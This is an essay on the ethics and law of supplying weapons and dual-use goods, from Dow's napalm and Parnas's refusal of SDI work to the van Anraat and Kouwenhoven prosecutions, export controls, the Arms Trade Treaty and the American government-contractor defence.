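In 1965 the Pentagon invited the seventeen American companies that made polystyrene to bid for contracts to produce napalm, the jellied petrol in firebombs. Polystyrene, an ordinary plastic used in cups and packaging, made up half of a new formula, Napalm B, which burned hotter and stuck more tightly than earlier kinds. The historian Robert Neer, writing for HistoryNet, says the largest order, worth $11 million, went to the United Technology Center in California, and Dow Chemical and Witco Chemical won contracts of up to $5 million each. Ten Dow employees mixed the company's napalm at a factory in Torrance, near Los Angeles.

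Few Americans objected when their air force burned Tokyo with napalm in 1945, or when it used the weapon in Korea. More objected during the Vietnam War, partly because of the quantity used. American forces dropped about 388,000 tons on Indochina between 1963 and 1973, twelve times as much as in the Korean War. Photographs of burned children also appeared in American magazines, at a time when many readers already doubted that the war was just.

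The critics therefore objected both to the war and to napalm itself. If the war was unjust, even a firm that supplied boots for it was contributing to a wrong. Supplying napalm was wrong even for a just war if the weapon was too cruel or too likely to burn civilians.

### Dow's defence

The napalm contract hardly mattered to Dow financially. Its president, H. D. Doan, wrote in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967) that the contract was worth about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of sales, and that he expected the share to halve in 1967. All of Dow's government business came to less than five per cent of sales. These small sums weakened the charge that Dow was profiteering from the war, but they also meant it could not argue that it needed the work. Executives at the United Technology Center did argue this when they met opponents in January 1966,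 according to the Stanford professor H. Bruce Franklin, who was one of those opponents. He recalled them adding that napalm would shorten the war and that whatever the government asked them to do was right.

Campaigners against napalm first targeted the United Technology Center, which planned to fill bombs on public land in Redwood City, south of San Francisco. In the spring of 1966, local campaigners collected 3,761 signatures for a referendum, but officials refused the petition and a judge rejected the campaigners' case, largely on a technicality. By late 1967 Dow was the only producer of napalm, and its recruiters were visiting 330 colleges a year, so students across the country could protest against the company on their own campuses.

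In October 1967 police with clubs attacked a sit-in against Dow at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, and students threw stones. The clash injured 75 protesters and ten police officers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*. Harvard students blockaded a recruiter in an office for seven hours. The University of Illinois Library's *Academic Freedom and Free Speech at U of I* records that the university disciplined 47 students after a sit-in that autumn and expelled seven of them.

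Protesters compared Dow's directors with the German industrialists tried at Nuremberg. Doan answered that the American government, unlike Hitler's, was "representative of and responsive to the will of the people". He said the company had also made its own moral judgement of the government's long-range goals and supported them. Dow would stop supporting the government, he said, if despotic leaders ever turned the country away from its historic purposes. He was willing to be judged if history proved the choice wrong.

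Doan's defence was better than the neutral merchant's because he did not claim that a seller takes no side. He accepted that a company should judge its customer, but he set the standard very low. Dow would judge the government's long-range goals and refuse only a despot. Most complaints about napalm fell short of calling the American government despotic. A person could support American democracy, and even the war, and still think it wrong to burn villages. Elections made the government answerable to American voters, but not to the Vietnamese villagers under the bombs.

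Doan relied on a letter from Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, whose own department was buying and using the napalm, to answer the charge that pilots used it indiscriminately. McNamara denied the charge and said the armed forces took every precaution they could "without hamstringing our military operations". Reporters had already published other accounts. In September 1965 the *New York Times* described a woman whose arms napalm had burned off. It also quoted a pilot who answered "Who the hell knows?" when a reporter asked whether a strike had killed civilians. A company doing due diligence would have had to weigh such reports against McNamara's assurance.

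Doan's best evidence came from soldiers. An infantry captain wrote to him that napalm had saved the lives of countless Americans, which is plausible, since pilots often dropped it close to troops who were in danger of being overrun. That is a strong reason to supply napalm for that purpose, but it does not justify dropping it on a village where guerrillas might be hiding. Nobody seems to have offered Dow terms that allowed the first use and forbade the second. The Medical Committee for Human Rights, which had received a few Dow shares as a gift, first proposed that the company sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people, which would have left the captain's men without it. The committee then proposed that Dow stop making it.

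Dow refused to put either proposal to its shareholders, and the committee took the dispute to court. Judge Edward Tamm (1970), in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, noted that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they made napalm in spite of business considerations, because they thought it right. He wrote that managers had no better claim than shareholders to make such choices, and no right to run a great corporation according to their "personal political or moral predilections". The ruling did not address whether napalm was wrong, but it raised the awkward question of whose conscience a company should follow. Dow let its shareholders vote in 1971. Fewer than three per cent of those voting supported the committee, as Justice Thurgood Marshall recorded in 1972 when the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

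By then Dow had been out of the napalm business for two years. Its contract expired in May 1969, but so few people noticed that students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter months later, as TIME's *Corporations* (1969) reported. Accounts differ on why the business ended. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Dow lost the bidding for a new contract, while Steve Propes writes in *Napalm Burned at City Hall* that it gave up the work because of the bad publicity. The first account is somewhat more likely, because Dow's board listened to the campaigners in May 1968 and still voted to renew. The company detected no loss of sales and said its recruitment held up.

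An enlisted man told Doan that the war "would not end" if companies like Dow suddenly refused to make napalm, and he was right. A subsidiary of the American Electric Company took over production in Long Beach, a few miles from Dow's plant. In April 1972, according to HistoryNet, the United States used more napalm than ever before to stop a North Vietnamese offensive.

### MIT and Lockheed

On 4 March 1969, scientists and students at MIT stopped their research for a day to protest against the military's influence on science. They wanted more work on environmental and social problems and less on weapons. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had dual-use expertise, having designed guidance systems for both the Apollo spacecraft and submarine-launched nuclear missiles. After further protests, MIT made the laboratory an independent company in 1973, and it continued to design missile guidance.

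The charge of bribery from the 1930s returned in 1975, when the aircraft maker Lockheed admitted paying at least $22 million to foreign officials and political parties. A Senate subcommittee under Frank Church exposed payments in several countries, and a Tokyo court later convicted former prime minister Kakuei Tanaka of taking Lockheed's money to help it sell airliners. Lockheed's executives said such payments were normal in the business and that a firm that refused to make them would lose orders to competitors. An earlier generation of executives had told the Nye Committee much the same. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials.

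### A shield nobody could test

Unlike Dow's critics, who objected to a weapon that worked, the software engineer David Parnas objected to taking money for one that he thought nobody could ever trust. In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was meant to do so by destroying enemy missiles in flight. In May 1985 its managers invited Parnas to join a panel on the computing. Its nine members were each paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas recalled in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987), or "Why I don't work on SDI", that the managers told him the project was a way out of the arms race. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why.

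*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can calculate the effect of those in between. Software lacks this continuity. Changing one digit can make a program do something completely different, and a large program has far more possible states than anyone could test. In practice, programmers make software reliable by letting people use it and correcting the errors that turn up. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to make these corrections.

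The missile shield's software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys, and the enemy could change the characteristics of both on the day of the battle. It would run on a network of computers, some of which the attack might already have destroyed. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the system.

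Parnas also did not think that mathematical proof could replace testing. He objected that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but computer scientists have since proved much larger programs correct. His more lasting objection was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for defending against an attack whose details the enemy would choose.

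John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained in a letter that scientists who called the software impossible were speaking "beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project. This was unfair to Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had not previously objected to defence research. But his case was strong against Reagan's promise and weaker against missile defence in general. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) argued that an untrustworthy shield would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence. A shield that stopped half the missiles would not allow that either, but it might still make an attack less attractive, because the attacker could not be sure which half would get through.

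Parnas had a separate reason for refusing the money. Several people told him they knew the missile defence software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest when the public and its representatives were paying in the hope that the system would work. In 1985 he said he was no expert on moral questions, but he still found "no justification" for keeping up the pretence to obtain funds. He also noted that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

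He later expanded the argument in his essay *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He argued that professionals are responsible for their own actions and must solve the client's real problem, not just please whoever is paying them. Colleagues had told him that the government would spend the money whatever he did. He replied that one person's refusal to drop litter won't get rid of it, but that it can't be got rid of unless people refuse.

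The duty Parnas described is one of honesty, and it applies equally to an engineer who is enthusiastic about weapons. He would still have had this duty if someone else would have taken his seat, because another consultant's willingness to mislead the client would not have made it honest for Parnas to do so. His refusal also had some effect because people heard about it. In December 1985 he told a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in the software (Michael Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

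### George the chemist

During the Vietnam War, philosophers took up the inconsequence argument, the old excuse that someone else would make the sale. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will advance the research much faster.

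George's colleague is making a stronger claim than Dow's defenders did. If he is right, taking the job will slow the development of the weapons. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, should therefore find the question easy and tell George to take it. Williams thought the question was hard and the utilitarian answer wrong in George's case. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams called this an attack on people's integrity, because it cuts them off from the convictions their lives are built on, requiring them to drop those convictions whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences.

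An obvious objection is that George may be protecting his integrity while other people suffer for it. If the zealous chemist would develop a weapon that kills thousands, and George could have delayed it until the war was over, the dead have a complaint against him too. Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a soldier about to kill twenty villagers offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

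Integrity is also a better defence for a chemist than for a company. George has one set of convictions, whereas Dow had thousands of shareholders, nearly all of whom voted against the doctors. Any supplier can say that its rivals are less scrupulous. The claim matters only if the supplier will go more slowly or take more care than they would, and a firm whose income depends on its output has little reason to do either.

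### A hundred bandits

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one bowl of a hundred beans, and each has plainly robbed somebody. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he made no perceptible difference to anyone, even though the villagers still go hungry.

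Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. Each bandit has taken a hundred hundredths of a lunch, which is one lunch, as before. By the same reasoning, a firm that makes one component among hundreds in a bomber cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that its part did very little.

But the bean example does not rebut the claim that someone else would do it. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, but when Dow stopped making napalm, another firm made it and the people it was used on gained nothing. In such cases, Glover considered the side effects of refusing, including the chance that others would copy the refusal, just as they might copy someone who gave in. He had little patience with the view that evil may come into the world so long as it does not come through me, which he thought showed too much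 concern for one's own virtue. So he accepted that the excuse could be sound in principle, but thought people used it far more often than they were entitled to.

### Before the sale and after it

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), James Christensen applied the argument to oppressive and aggressive governments. British politicians had often used it. When Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

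A seller can use the argument after a sale, to say that it made no difference, or before one, to say that it probably will not. Used afterwards, the argument can excuse recklessness. Suppose a seller sees good evidence that nobody else is offering the weapons, sells them anyway, and later learns that a rival had been offering the same weapons at the same price. The sale made no difference, but the seller had good reason to expect that it would. Christensen thinks a seller should start by presuming that weapons matter, since buyers seldom pay for weapons they don't expect to affect anybody, or choose a supplier who offers them no advantage.

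The prospective form avoids that fault but needs a great deal of evidence. The seller must know not only that a rival is willing to supply the goods, but also whether it can deliver the same quantity at the same time, whether its government will allow the export, and what price it will charge. Britain sometimes issued open licences that set no limit on quantity, including one in 2015 for riot-control equipment for Hong Kong. If a government does not know how much it has allowed a firm to sell, it can hardly claim that the sales made no difference.

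Christensen then asks whether the argument would work even with perfect evidence. He borrows a variation on Jim's case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldier intends to kill one villager whatever happens and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager will be no worse off if Jim accepts, yet it is surely wrong for Jim to kill. Selling tear gas to a government that would get it elsewhere may look similar.

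Christensen points out, however, that Jim means to kill the villager, because that is how he earns the jellybeans, whereas an arms exporter usually wants only to be paid. The exporter's plan would succeed even if rebels blew up the weapons on the day of delivery. The jellybean case therefore shows that harming someone deliberately can be wrong even when it changes nothing, but it doesn't show the same about a sale whose harm the seller merely foresees. Christensen suggests that such a sale may still be exploitation, because the seller treats other people's helplessness as a chance to make money. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but does so by helping the bereaved.

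### Insults that add up

Christensen's own reply is meant to persuade even people who care only about consequences. He argues that a sale can hurt its victims by conveying to them that the seller gives their lives no weight, which he calls an expressed harm. Whether it occurs depends on what the victims reasonably take the seller to mean, even if they are mistaken. A protester being tear-gassed cannot tell an exporter who would sell only when the sale made no difference from one who would sell regardless.

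These harms matter because they accumulate. If Britain sells a consignment of tear gas, its sale replaces one the United States might have made. But several countries can offer tear gas at once, or invite the same police chief to their arms fairs, and Christensen writes in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that each offer is a further insult. By this reasoning, all the companies that bid for the napalm contracts, including the losing bidders, may have insulted Vietnamese villagers.

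The reply does identify a harm that another supplier would not have caused anyway, but it is less clear that the harm is large. Someone the police have just gassed may not care much which foreigners offered the police the gas. Christensen accepts that an expressed harm does not settle the matter by itself, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the sale has no benefits to weigh against it. A secret sale would also insult nobody, since an expressed harm requires a victim who knows about it. Christensen answers that there are separate reasons to want the arms trade to be public, such as exposing corruption, but this means that expressed harms cannot explain what is wrong with a secret sale. He also imagines a seller who cancels the insult by giving much of the profit to the protesters, but he doubts that any government would do this.

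### What a withdrawal does to the market

The inconsequence argument relies on other suppliers replacing everything that a withdrawing supplier would have sold. They may not replace all of it, because replacing the missing goods usually costs more, so the price rises and buyers buy slightly less.

Suppose armies buy 10,000 missiles a year and one firm withdraws 100 of them, or 1 per cent. Let *d*, the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and let *s*, the elasticity of supply, be the percentage by which the other firms raise their output. The price rises until the cut in purchases and the other firms' extra output together equal the missing 1 per cent. If it rises by *x* per cent, then *dx* + *sx* = 1, so *x* = 1/(*d* + *s*). Total sales fall by *dx* per cent, which is *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the amount withdrawn.

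With *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 2, the price rises by 0.4 per cent and buyers take 0.2 per cent fewer missiles. Withdrawing 100 missiles therefore reduces the total by 20, because the other firms make the remaining 80. The result depends heavily on the two elasticities.

| Market | *d* | *s* | Missiles removed per 100 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Many rivals with spare capacity | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
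| Rivals that can barely expand | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 |
| A buyer that will pay almost any price | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |

Weapons contracts are often all or nothing, so a government may never buy exactly 20 fewer missiles. The figure is then an average, and a reduction of 20 missiles in 100 might mean a one-in-five chance that the whole order falls through. Even buyers who replace every missile pay more for them, which leaves less money for other weapons or for schools. The buyer decides which of these to cut, so the higher price may hurt the people the firm hoped to protect.

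The same calculation applies when the buyer is defending itself against an invasion, so a firm that withdraws on principle removes 20 missiles from the defence. A supplier that uses the inconsequence argument to reject blame must also give up credit. If another firm would have made the same napalm, Dow made no difference to the deaths of the people it burned or to the survival of the infantry captain's men. Doan claimed credit for supplying soldiers while printing a letter that said his refusal would change nothing.

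### When somebody else really would

Dow's napalm is close to the best case for the inconsequence argument. Seventeen companies made the main ingredient, a handful of workers could mix the product, and the buyer was a wealthy government at war. Dow's lawyers added that the government might be able to order it to make napalm under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A refusal by Dow would have reduced the supply very little, if at all. The argument also has some force wherever several firms can do the same work, as when Palantir took over Google's part in a Pentagon drone-imagery project decades later.

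Even then, the argument is not a complete defence. It did not save Bruno Tesch, and a person can help with a wrong that would have happened anyway. But the presence of another willing supplier can reduce the good a refusal would achieve. This matters most when the person refusing would lose a lot, as George would have, and when the buyer also has a legitimate use for the product. Dow would have lost almost nothing by refusing, so its case rested on the soldiers' need for napalm and on how the air force was using it.

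The argument is much weaker when the supplier has a rare skill. By Parnas's account, no one on the missile-defence panel had built battle-management software, so the government could find a new member more easily than one with his judgement. A technical lead has a similar effect for as long as it lasts. If rivals need three years to match a guidance system, someone else may eventually sell one, but a refusal still delays the buyer by up to three years, which is longer than some wars last.

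The reply that someone else would supply the military also fails when one supplier's refusal leads others to refuse. Norbert Wiener had hoped for this when he refused to share his paper on missiles. If each refusal leads on average to half of another, the first removes two suppliers in total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). Later refusals also count for more, because fewer firms remain to fill the gap. If all seventeen polystyrene makers had refused to make napalm, the air force would have had a serious problem, although each could have said truthfully that its own refusal would make no difference.

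The law on bribery shows that a rule adopted by one country can spread to others, though slowly. After Congress responded to the Lockheed scandal by banning bribes to foreign officials, American companies complained that foreign rivals would pay the bribes instead, and for years some probably did. Germany still allowed its companies to deduct foreign bribes from their taxes in the 1990s. But the United States kept pressing other governments to adopt the same rule, and in 1997 most of the world's rich countries signed a convention against bribing foreign officials.

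## Legal responsibility for what buyers do, from the arming of Iraq to 2026

In 1983 a Dutch company, KBS, delivered 500 tons of thiodiglycol to Iraq, which was at war with Iran. Factories use the chemical in inks and dyes, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, says the unusual size of the order later led people to assume it was meant for mustard gas. KBS needed no export licence because thiodiglycol was not yet on the list of controlled goods.

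Iraqi forces used mustard gas and other chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and civilians, and against Kurds in northern Iraq. Their attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but did not regulate trade in its ingredients.

### Frans van Anraat

By the end of 1984 other sellers of thiodiglycol had stopped supplying Iraq, and from 1985 it depended completely on Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader. He bought more than 1,100 tons in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). The Court of Appeal in The Hague calculated that he had supplied at least 38 per cent of the thiodiglycol Iraq received between 1980 and 1988.

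Dutch prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. In December 2005 the District Court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to fifteen years in prison, the maximum it thought it could impose. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reported that the presiding judge said van Anraat could not excuse himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened without him. This inconsequence argument was weak on the facts, since Iraq had no other source. Dutch law would have rejected it even if there had been another, because the help only has to have made the crime easier.

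The appeal judges found that van Anraat knew Iraq was turning his chemical, thiodiglycol, into mustard gas. They found he also knew that Iraq was in a long war and had already used the gas, so he was well aware that it would do so again. Thiodiglycol has innocent uses, but because mustard gas has no lawful use in war, the judges needed little more than his knowledge of what Iraq was making to conclude that he knew he was helping with a crime. In the Zyklon B trial of 1946, by contrast, the same product was used to kill both lice and people, so knowing what the product was did not show that a supplier knew of the crime.

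Genocide was harder to prove because it requires an intent to destroy a group. The District Court ruled that Iraq's campaign against the Kurds went far beyond any military purpose and was genocide. It acquitted van Anraat of complicity because it had not been shown that he knew of the genocidal intent when he made his deliveries, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The appeal judges also acquitted him. They noted that international tribunals had sometimes required a helper to know of the genocidal intent, while Dutch law might require only that he knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of it. They did not choose between these standards because the evidence did not meet even the lower one. Van der Wilt (2008), in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, observes that the two courts' grounds for acquittal differed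 significantly.

The Court of Appeal raised Van Anraat's sentence to seventeen years in May 2007, although the prosecution had asked for only fifteen. The court could do this because he had committed the offence several times. The judges said he had been "driven by naked greed", according to a report quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007). Van Anraat then argued before the Supreme Court that the 1925 ban on gas no longer had legal force because napalm and nuclear weapons had been so widely used. The court dismissed his appeal in 2009, but cut his sentence by six months because the case had lasted so long. Another court later ordered him to hand over €540,000 of his profits, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented seventeen of the victims. The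 money was to go to the Dutch state, and the victims were still trying to obtain €25,000 each.

### Rifles for Liberia

A second Dutch case involved ordinary weapons, which an army can use lawfully. Guus Kouwenhoven ran two logging companies in Liberia during the civil war of 1999–2003 and used them to import arms for President Charles Taylor's forces, in breach of a United Nations embargo. The companies also provided vehicles, sites and staff, some of whom joined the fighting. The courts disagreed about the evidence. One acquitted Kouwenhoven of all charges in 2008, but another convicted him in 2017 of illegal arms imports and complicity in war crimes, and sentenced him to nineteen years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. By then he was in South Africa, and the Netherlands had to request his extradition.

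According to the International Crimes Database's *The Public Prosecutor v. Guus Kouwenhoven*, the court found that Kouwenhoven must have known the weapons would be used in the conflict, and had exposed himself to a significant probability that others would commit war crimes. Lawyers call this conditional intent, which means that a person foresees that a crime may result from his actions, accepts the risk and goes ahead. The prosecution did not have to prove that Kouwenhoven wanted war crimes or was certain they would follow. *Correspondents' Report* (2015), which covers another Dutch case, describes the test for conditional intent as "a conscious acceptance of the likely consequences of one's actions".

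Conditional intent requires the prosecution to prove less than the Anglo-American tests of purpose and knowledge do. But it still depends on what the accused actually foresaw, so an arms dealer who honestly but foolishly trusted his customer would have a defence. Kouwenhoven, by contrast, knew how violent Taylor's fighters were.

Few other suppliers have faced a trial like these. UCALL Blog's *Dutch Court of Appeal holds businessman liable for complicity in war crimes* notes that both defendants were individuals who were more or less their own companies, and that neither had political support left at home or in the country he had supplied. A large arms company with government backing would be much harder to prosecute, and prosecutors would have to establish which of its thousands of employees knew what.

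### Lists, licences and end-use checks

Governments started to control the ingredients of chemical weapons while van Anraat was still selling them. In June 1985, fifteen countries met in Brussels, at Australia's suggestion, to compare their rules on exporting these chemicals. His first shipment reached Iraq at about the same time, and he kept selling for almost three more years. The countries became known as the Australia Group, which now has more than forty members and also covers biological materials and equipment.

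The group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its members agree on common lists, and each enforces them through its own law. They also tell one another when they refuse a sale, and a member considering essentially the same sale is expected to consult the one that refused it. This makes it harder for a trader to say that another country would have supplied the goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is binding, has also barred its members since 2000 from selling thiodiglycol to the few states outside the convention, with exceptions for weak mixtures.

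The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, does similar work for conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including machine tools, sensors, electronics and encryption. It replaced a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member. Decisions need every member's consent, so Russia has been able to block changes to the lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members report some export refusals to one another, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

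An exporter in the European Union who wants to sell a dual-use product abroad normally goes through the following steps:

1. The exporter compares the product with the EU's control list, which combines the lists of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and similar bodies. Thiodiglycol appears by name. A machine tool is on the list only if it is accurate enough.
2. The exporter checks the buyer and destination against sanctions and embargoes. Even an unlisted product may need a licence, depending on its use and destination.
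3. The buyer signs a statement saying who will use the product, where and for what, and often promises not to resell it without permission.
4. Licensing officials consider whether the order makes sense. They may ask why a small dye works needs 200 tons of thiodiglycol, consult the intelligence services and look for refusals by other governments.
5. The officials refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes on condition that the exporter proves delivery or the buyer accepts an inspection. Customs officers can stop the goods at the border if the papers do not match.

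The end-use statement is the weakest part of this procedure, because a buyer who plans to make poison gas will lie about it. Van Anraat's chain of companies would have made such a lie harder to detect. Governments also check mostly before shipment and rarely inspect a foreign factory years later.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and it took effect at the end of 2014. It applies to tanks, artillery, combat aircraft, warships, missiles, small arms and some other conventional weapons, with narrower rules for their ammunition and parts. It does not cover most dual-use goods. The treaty binds the states that have joined, which do not include the United States or Russia. It affects a company only through the law of the company's own country.

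Article 6 prohibits a state from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It also prohibits a transfer if the state knows at the time of authorisation that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk. Officials must consider whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether the buyer could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. They must also consider whether measures such as training or promises from the buyer could reduce the risk. If an "overriding" risk of one of the listed harms remains, they must refuse the export.

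The treaty does not define "overriding". Some governments read it as allowing them to weigh the danger of abuses against the security benefits of the sale, while many campaigners say a clear risk of serious violations should be enough to block it. On the first reading, a state could accept a substantial risk that an ally would bomb civilians because it thought the ally's defence was important. Article 6 raises a similar difficulty, because a government that avoids asking what its customer's air force is doing may never have the knowledge that would oblige it to stop supplying it. Article 7 limits this by requiring an objective assessment, and the treaty encourages, but does not require, states to reassess a licence when new information arrives.

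### What the UN expects of companies

The UN Human Rights Council addressed companies directly in 2011, when it endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They are not binding law. They expect every company to do human rights due diligence, and what it should do about any harm it finds depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | An example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
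| It causes the harm | A security firm's own guards beat detainees | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | A firm customises software so that a police force known for torture can find dissidents | Stop contributing, press the police to change, and help to put the harm right |
| The harm is directly linked to its products through a business relationship | An army uses a firm's ordinary lorries, bought from a dealer, in a massacre | Use any influence it has, and consider ending the relationship |

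A supplier would usually prefer to be in the last row, because the principles do not expect a company to compensate people for harm that is merely linked to its products. But the UN's human rights office has advised that a bank which knows about such harm and does nothing for a long time may eventually be contributing to it. By the same reasoning, the lorry maker's position gets worse if it learns of the massacre and then sells the army more lorries.

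### "The government gave us a licence"

Arms companies often answer questions about how buyers use their products by saying that the government licensed the sale. This answer has some merit, because governments have intelligence services and embassies, which most companies lack, and voters can remove a government but don't elect a company's directors. A company that put its own judgement above the government's could also leave an ally without ammunition in the middle of a war.

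Critics reply that a licence allows a company to make a sale but does not require it to. The Guiding Principles state that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights regardless of what governments do, and that this responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. A licence may also be years old by the time the buyer uses the weapons, and a company with technicians at the buyer's air base may know more about their use than the officials who signed the licence. In 2019 Amnesty International asked 22 arms companies how they met their human rights responsibilities. Fourteen did not reply, and Amnesty thought the other eight gave inadequate explanations.

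The licence defence has worked in court. In 1992 British prosecutors accused three executives of Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, of deceiving the government about tools they had exported to Iraq. The executives had described the tools as civilian, though Iraq wanted them to make munitions. The trial collapsed when a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted that he had known this and had encouraged the industry to stress peaceful uses. One of the accused had also been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence. The government's knowledge undermined the charge of deception, but the tools were still useful to Saddam Hussein's army, so that knowledge is a poor reason to treat a licence as proof that a sale was right.

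How much a licence proves depends on how governments decide whether to grant one. During the 1990s, the main Western exporters promised to consider human rights when approving arms sales. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, tested those promises on sales of major weapons by the United States, Britain, France and Germany to developing countries from 1992 to 2004. For each exporter, they examined which countries received any weapons and how the exporter divided its sales among them. They controlled for the buyers' wealth, military capacity, conflicts, alliances, trade and distance from the seller.

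A government's human rights record made no detectable difference to whether the United States, Britain, France or Germany supplied it with weapons. Among the countries that were supplied, those with worse records received a larger share of American weapons. Autocracies received larger shares of British and French weapons, while Germany favoured democracies. In an analysis focused on the worst abusers, these countries were more likely than others to get American weapons, and Germany's preference for democracies disappeared. Military allies and important trading partners were generally more likely to receive weapons.

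Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that these results do not rule out governments sometimes refusing a sale on principle. Their data exclude small arms, which police and soldiers often use against civilians. Shannon Blanton had earlier found that abusive governments were less likely to qualify for American arms. Her figures included small arms but counted sales agreements instead of deliveries, and Perkins and Neumayer suspect her result differed partly because she did not allow for alliances, trade or military capacity. Perkins and Neumayer's data also end before EU members made their code on arms exports binding in 2008, and a decade before the Arms Trade Treaty took effect. Governments may have improved since then. Still, on this evidence a company in the 1990s had little reason to assume that a licence meant officials had found the buyer's human rights record acceptable.

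The European Union's due-diligence directive of 2024 does little to make companies check what military buyers do with their products. It requires very large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and among their suppliers. On the selling side, it covers only distribution, transport and storage carried out for the company, not the customer's use of the product. For weapons and controlled dual-use goods, it excludes even those activities once a government has authorised the export. A missile maker covered by the directive must therefore look for harm at the mine that produced its metals, but need not check how an air force uses its missiles. Amendments in early 2026 narrowed the directive further, to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and the duties begin only in 2029.

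### The American contractor defence

American law gives some military suppliers stronger protection than a licence does. In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, arguing among other things that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outwards.

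In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The Court reasoned that designing a military aircraft means trading safety against combat performance, and that the law protects the government from being sued over such choices. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, the Court argued, it would raise its prices and the government would pay in the end.

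The condition about warnings is the best part of the rule, because without it a manufacturer would be safer keeping quiet about a known danger. But Congress had not passed any law creating this defence. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* notes that many critics have found the ruling inconsistent with the general approach of Antonin Scalia, who wrote it and who usually objected when judges made law without a text to support it.

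*Boyle* concerns products that fail, whereas most objections to arms sales concern products that work as intended, such as napalm that burns a village. Even so, a federal appeals court used the defence in 2008 to reject claims by American veterans against Dow and other makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the armed forces had sprayed over Vietnam. Vietnamese plaintiffs lost on the same day, but because international law had not clearly forbidden the herbicide at the time.

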